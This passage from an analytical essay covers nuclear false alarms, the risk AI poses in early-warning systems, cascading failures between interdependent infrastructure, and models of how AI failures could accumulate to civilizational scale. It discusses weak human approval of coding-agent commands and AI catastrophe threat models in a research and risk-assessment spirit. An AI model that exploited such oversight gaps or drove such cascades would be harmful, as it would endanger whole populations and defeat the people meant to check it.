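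This is why Barrett and colleagues recommend keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast, which would give more warning of an attack. In their model, the median yearly risk falls from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries do this. They also consider Podvig's proposal that each country take its missiles off alert part of the time, without revealing when. If both did so half the time, the risk would fall by about half. That result follows almost directly from the assumption that a country whose missiles are off alert cannot launch by mistake. But it illustrates an advantage of making weapons slower to fire, since this works whatever caused the false alarm.

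In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997), Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel argued for ending constant readiness. One objection is that each country would find it hard to verify that the other had done so. Another is that some versions of the proposal could make a crisis less stable.

### What AI could change

AI could help this system distinguish missile launches from sunlight on clouds, combine data from many sensors into a single assessment, and recommend a response.

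Better detection would reduce the number of false alarms, and so the chances of a mistake, but the false alarms that remained might be harder to recognise. A filter that removed every implausible alarm would leave only those that looked like a real attack, and officers who rarely saw a false alarm would have less reason to doubt an alarm. Petrov's alarm came from a system whose designers were proud that computers, rather than people, assessed the data.

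Officers recognised the 1979 and 1980 alarms as false because they could compare NORAD's processed picture with separate data from the sensors. An AI system that combined all the data into a single threat score could remove that check, because an error in the system would affect everything the officers saw. Podvig imagines the June 1980 officers facing an assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of a few odd numbers. Calling NORAD might not have helped them if nobody there knew how the system had produced the assessment. Keeping a separate display of the original sensor data would reduce this danger.

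AI could effectively lengthen or shorten the time available for a decision. In the crisis example, if AI halved the average time needed to explain a false alarm, six minutes would be as good as 12 were before. But if commanders used the faster analysis to justify deciding in three minutes, they would lose the whole benefit.

A 2024 paper from the Institute for Security and Technology argues that nuclear command systems should not use AI at all, because nobody can assure it to the standard they require, and that they should use less software wherever hardware is easier to verify. Excluding AI is a reasonable default for anything that could contribute to a launch. Using less software would not have been enough in June 1980, when a piece of hardware failed and NORAD fixed the problem partly by adding software checks.

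### Would people overrule the warning?

Governments have mostly responded by promising to keep people in charge. In November 2024, the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, had said that AI should not decide how and when to use them.

Such promises of human control rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, which is worth doing. The Soviet Union came fairly close to building one in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system that could start a retaliatory strike under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, though a few officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. But people controlled the decision to launch in every false alarm described here, so these promises would not have prevented any of them. They also barely address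 how much AI can shape the information a leader uses to decide.

The protection people provide depends on whether they will overrule a false warning, and the historical evidence on this is mixed. Petrov overruled a computer, and in October 1979 the Pentagon's duty officer departed from procedure because he doubted a radar. In June 1980, SAC's duty officer twice sent crews to their aircraft even though no sensor had detected an attack. The second time, NORAD already knew that its equipment was producing false warnings.

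SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack, so the response did not necessarily show blind trust in a computer. After the June alarms, new instructions required the officer to compare NORAD's data with the sensors first under most conditions. A person who has to follow a checklist provides little independent judgement, and Podvig notes that the officers' checklist had no option for distrusting the display.

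People seem to have followed the warnings when the response was minor and reversible, and to have looked for confirmation before doing anything more drastic. This was sensible, but it depended on having something to check the warning against. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command that they could have read. The testers were not trained officers and had far less at stake, so the result is weak evidence about nuclear warning. But it suggests that asking someone to approve a machine's proposal is a poor safeguard unless that person has a reason to doubt it, time to check it and permission to refuse.

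## What it would take to reach civilizational scale

A false nuclear alarm could lead to a worldwide disaster within minutes because the weapons are already in place. Almost any other failure would have to damage something people cannot live without, spread around the world, get past efforts to stop it, and leave people unable to recover.

### The steps between a local failure and a worldwide one

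*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks a severe catastrophe into three parts: a critical system whose breakdown could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form, a mechanism that spreads the breakdown worldwide, and a failure to prevent or limit it. The food supply is one such system. A large asteroid would raise dust that spreads through the atmosphere and blocks the sunlight crops need, and people might be unable to deflect the asteroid. A regional crop failure falls far short of this because no mechanism spreads it to other regions.

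Computer failures often spread very easily but have little direct effect on critical systems. The Slammer worm reached most of its targets around the world in ten minutes but caused no food shortages. A software failure could do civilizational harm only if something like the food or water supply depended on the software so heavily that people could not manage without it.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence: prevention, response and resilience. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is

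c × g × e,

where c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe at all, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe then ends in extinction. If c is 10% and the other two are 1% each, the risk of extinction is 1 in 100,000. The risk of a global catastrophe, which is closer to what civilizational scale means here, is c × g, or 1 in 1,000.

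Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the risk of extinction if the other two stay the same. They may not, because prevention can change which catastrophes remain, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. Suppose one catastrophe in 100 would become global, and a safety programme prevents 50 of the 99 that would have stayed small. The programme halves c but doubles g, and the global catastrophe still happens. Fewer minor outages are therefore only weak evidence that a very large one has become less likely.

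A small failure can grow in a few large jumps, as CrowdStrike's bad file did, or cascade through many smaller steps, as the Slammer worm did. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the first route *leverage*. It leaves few chances to intervene, but a safeguard at the right point, such as a staged rollout, can prevent most of the damage. A cascade leaves more chances to intervene, and intervening early is most effective.

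Cotton-Barratt and colleagues come close to the argument about accidents when they consider how a catastrophe could kill everyone directly. It could be present everywhere people might live, like a deadly toxin throughout the atmosphere, or people could carry it with them, like a disease. Otherwise, killing everyone would take either extraordinary bad luck or someone deliberately trying to leave no survivors. A software failure without a goal would be very unlikely to reach submarine crews and isolated peoples, which is a good reason to doubt that it could directly kill everyone.

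It is a much weaker reason to doubt that such a failure could reach civilizational scale, which requires far less than extinction. Even extinction could happen indirectly. In one of the paper's examples, a false alarm starts a nuclear war in which nobody is trying to kill everyone, but smoke in the atmosphere cools the planet and survivors can't grow enough food.

Sienicki and Sienicki's rule that each level of harm needs its own evidence also applies to the steps between levels. For a blackout to grow into a worldwide disaster, other grids would have to fail, operators would have to be unable to switch to manual control, and repairs would have to come too late. The steps can also affect one another. A country may still have generators, fuel and engineers after a disaster but be unable to bring them together because its telephones are down.

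### Cascades between networks that depend on each other

A failure might spread from one critical system to another if the two depend on each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) presents the best-known model of this. The model has two networks, which we can think of as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, which in turn needs power from that station. Links within each network are random, and a node works only while it belongs to its network's main connected group.

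Suppose some power stations fail. Their computers lose power and fail too, which cuts other computers off from the main group in the computer network, so the power stations that depend on those computers also stop. Losing these stations cuts off still more stations, and the failures spread back and forth between the two networks until no more stations or computers fail.

Let k be the average number of links per node within a network, p the fraction of nodes left after the first failures, and S the fraction still working at the end. For a single network,

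S = p(1 − e^(−kS)).

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the surviving group. With two networks, the node and its partner both need such a link, so the expression is squared:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

With four links per node, a single network shrinks gradually as it loses nodes, and some of it keeps working until 75% of the nodes have gone. Two dependent networks collapse abruptly. If 38% of their nodes fail at the start, about 37% are still working at the end, but if 40% fail, none are. A single network would still have 53% of its nodes working after losing 40%.

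The collapse is abrupt because a small surviving group cannot sustain itself in both networks at once. If the group contains a small fraction S of the nodes, and nodes average k links in each network, a node's chance of being linked to the group is roughly kS in one network and (kS)² in both. Halving the group therefore cuts the chance of a link in both networks to a quarter, and the group keeps shrinking. In a single network, halving the group only halves the chance of a link, so a small group can last.

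"Abrupt" here refers to the size of the initial damage, and the collapse itself can be slow. In the example with 40% of nodes removed, the working share falls to 43% after two rounds of failures and 34% after five. The loss then slows to about 1.5 percentage points a round for a while, and operators might well think the cascade was ending. But the working share then falls faster and reaches zero in the fifteenth round.

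Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few highly connected nodes, which help a single network withstand random failures, make networks that depend on each other more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a node with very few links in another, and the hub fails when that node is cut off.

Real power grids differ from this model in ways that mostly make them safer. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) compared the model with simulations of the Polish grid that included the physics of power flow. In a real grid, the communication network lets operators see an overload and reduce demand before more lines fail, and the communication equipment usually has backup batteries.

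When 5% of the simulated grid's nodes were knocked out, adding connections to the communication network made the grid more robust in two of three versions. The exception was the version where power equipment shut down as soon as it lost communication. Korkali and colleagues consider that design unrealistic, but it shows that a badly designed connection can do harm.

There is also little evidence that cascades of this kind happen. *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks* (Danziger and Barabási, 2020) notes that a decade of research had produced no convincing case of a power failure setting off a chain of failures across other infrastructure. In Italy's blackout of September 2003, which researchers often cite as an example, communication failures delayed the recovery by making it harder for operators to coordinate, but they did not bring down more of the grid.

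Cascades do happen within a single grid. On 28 April 2025, one blacked out all of mainland Spain and Portugal, in Europe's most severe blackout for more than 20 years. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another. The final collapse took about 90 seconds, as heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports, but the rest of the European grid had no significant disturbance because a simple barrier disconnected it from Spain automatically, faster than any person could have.

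### Two sectors that each need the other to restart

Danziger and Barabási think dependence between systems does more harm by slowing repairs than by causing failures. A flooded road can stop a crew from reaching a power cut that the road did not cause. When a tropical storm flooded the Houston area in September 2019, crews repaired more than 95% of the outages over 30 km from a flooded road within ten hours, but only 60% of those within 5 km. Repairs far from the flooding went as fast as they would have without a storm, so a general shortage of crews does not explain the delay.

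In the worst case, neither system can recover because each is waiting for the other. Suppose a region's power stations burn gas, and its gas pumps run on electricity. Each sector needs 10% of the other's normal output just to keep its equipment running. Each percentage point above that lets it produce two points of its own output the next day. If both sectors are running at x percent today, then tomorrow they can run at

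2 × (x − 10) percent,

but never below zero or above 100.

If a storm cuts both sectors to 30%, they recover to 40%, 60% and then 100% within three days. If it cuts them to 15%, they fall to 10% the next day and to zero the day after. Below the dividing line of 20%, the region stays dark even if every pump and power station is in perfect condition.

A modest outside supply can end the deadlock. If emergency generators and stored gas give each sector an extra 12 points a day, both recover from zero to full output in five days, reaching 4%, 12%, 28%, 60% and then 100%. With only 8 points they never restart, because the equipment needs 10%.

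Danziger and Barabási's mathematical model has the same two outcomes. Both networks recover from small disturbances, but a large enough one leaves them stuck in what Danziger and Barabási call a "catch 22". Keeping a damaged system going is much easier than restarting one that has stopped completely.

Texas had a milder version of this problem during the cold weather of February 2021. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), a presentation by the US energy regulator, reports that an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was unavailable for more than two days, nearly half of the state's record winter demand. The grid operator ordered rolling blackouts to protect the rest of the grid. These unexpectedly cut power to facilities that produced and processed natural gas, which many of the state's power stations burn. According to MMUA's *Final Report Released on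 February Electric Grid Outages*, nobody knows how much these cuts added to the shortage, because many of the gas facilities were not on any list of critical customers. The cold also stopped gas facilities directly, so the gas and power sectors shared a cause of failure as well as depending on each other.

Spain and Portugal restored power, although some of the stations meant to start without outside electricity failed to do so. A region that loses power can also ask its neighbours for electricity, fuel and spare parts. After a worldwide failure there might be no unaffected neighbour, so emergency supplies would have to be in place already. This is the best reason to think that a worldwide blackout would be harder to recover from than separate blackouts in the same regions.

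### Many small failures instead of one large one

AI failures might cause civilizational harm without any single one becoming very large. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual picture of a sudden catastrophe with an *accumulative hypothesis*, in which many smaller disruptions from AI could gradually weaken society's ability to cope until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

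Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated videos have ruined public debate, hackers use insecure household devices as tools, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of jobs, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other.

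In this story, people deliberately spread the propaganda and launch the cyberattack, so it is not an example of harm without a goal. But the hypothesis doesn't require the final shock to be deliberate. In a society that fragile, a faulty update that took down the same grids might do as much damage.

Societies also repair damage and learn from failures. Suppose a society has 100 points of spare capacity, such as backup equipment, savings and public trust. Ten failures a year use up 2 points each, and the society restores half of what is missing every year. The shortfall levels off at 40 points. If the society restores only a fifth each year, the shortfall climbs towards 100, and almost nothing is left for the next shock. If it also learns enough to halve the number of failures, the shortfall levels off at 50 even with the slower repairs. Small failures, however numerous, therefore lead to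 collapse only if they outpace repair or slow it down.

Long-distance telephone networks, airliners and trading systems have all improved after accidents, and after the Iberian blackout a panel of 49 experts recommended a remedy for every factor it had identified. But learning from one fault does not prevent a different one, as Cloudflare's second outage and NORAD's false alarms of 1980 showed.

Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. One example is Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread worldwide, but much weaker evidence that people could not recover, because economies and supply chains largely did.

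The hypothesis also needs the failures to make each other worse. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) separates this claim from two others: that AI will cause several kinds of harm, and that together they will be enough for a catastrophe. Bales argues only that all three claims are plausible enough to deserve study. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a small historical example of such an interaction. The deadliest accident in aviation history was a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the crowding removed a safeguard because planes could no longer taxi and take off on separate routes.

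The accumulative hypothesis seems possible but unproven. Its supporters would have to show that spare capacity is shrinking from year to year, and Kasirzadeh accepts that how to detect this is a question for future research.

### How far the recorded failures fell short

Most of the failures below lacked more than one of the steps. The last column gives the step whose absence did most to limit the harm.

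| Case | What carried the failure | Time to stop | Extent | What ended it | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, 1980 | Nodes copying three bad messages | Several hours | Almost the whole network | A patch to ignore the messages | Damage to a critical system |
| AT&T, 1990 | Calls from recovering switches | About 9 hours | About 65 million failed calls | Less traffic between switches | Global spread |
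| Slammer, 2003 | Self-copying packets | About an hour | At least 75,000 computers | Too few new targets, then blocking | Damage to a critical system |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A loop that kept sending orders | 45 minutes | $460 million lost by one firm | Staff stopped the orders | Global spread |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Faulty sensor readings and repeated commands | 4½ months from the first crash | 346 deaths | Grounding of the fleet | Global spread |
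| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One file sent to all customers | 78 minutes, then about 10 days of repairs | 8.5 million computers | A corrected file and manual repairs | Failed recovery |
| AWS, 2025 | Retries and backlogs after a database fault | About 14 hours | Mostly one region | Limits on incoming work, and restarts | Global spread |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | One file sent to the whole network | About 3 hours | Websites worldwide | An old copy of the file | Failed response |
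| FAA ground stop, 2026 | A flood of connection attempts | About 5 hours | Departures across the US | Blocking two sites | Global spread |
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data shown as a real attack | 6 to 8 minutes | A brief military alert | Separate data from the sensors | Failed response |

None of the failures in the table came close to civilizational scale. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Several million deaths would be roughly 10,000 times the toll of the 737 MAX crashes, the deadliest failure in the table.

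The Slammer, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures spread worldwide without becoming catastrophes, so global reach alone is not enough. CrowdStrike's file left the hardware intact, and technicians could repair the computers one at a time. Even if it had destroyed all 8.5 million affected computers, manufacturers ship roughly 250 million PCs a year and could have replaced them with about two weeks' production. To reach civilizational scale, a bad update would have to disable a much larger share of the world's computers, including those that run power, water and food distribution, and keep them disabled until stocks ran out.

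NORAD's alarm lasted only minutes and hurt nobody, yet it was probably closer to civilizational harm than anything else in the table. A nuclear war could have caused damage on that scale across the world, and recovery would have been very hard. In the other cases, several more things would have had to go wrong.

Most of these failures also ended quickly because the people fixing them could rely on services that were still working. CrowdStrike's customers had electricity, and their technicians could travel to the broken machines. The ARPANET's staff, however, depended on the network they were trying to repair. AI could make this more common. Bales suggests that AI systems might make fewer errors than the people they replace but cause larger accidents, because a single fault could bring down a whole interconnected system. If the same model ran the power grid, the telephone network and the software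 that engineers use to repair both, one fault in the model could cause an outage and delay the repair.
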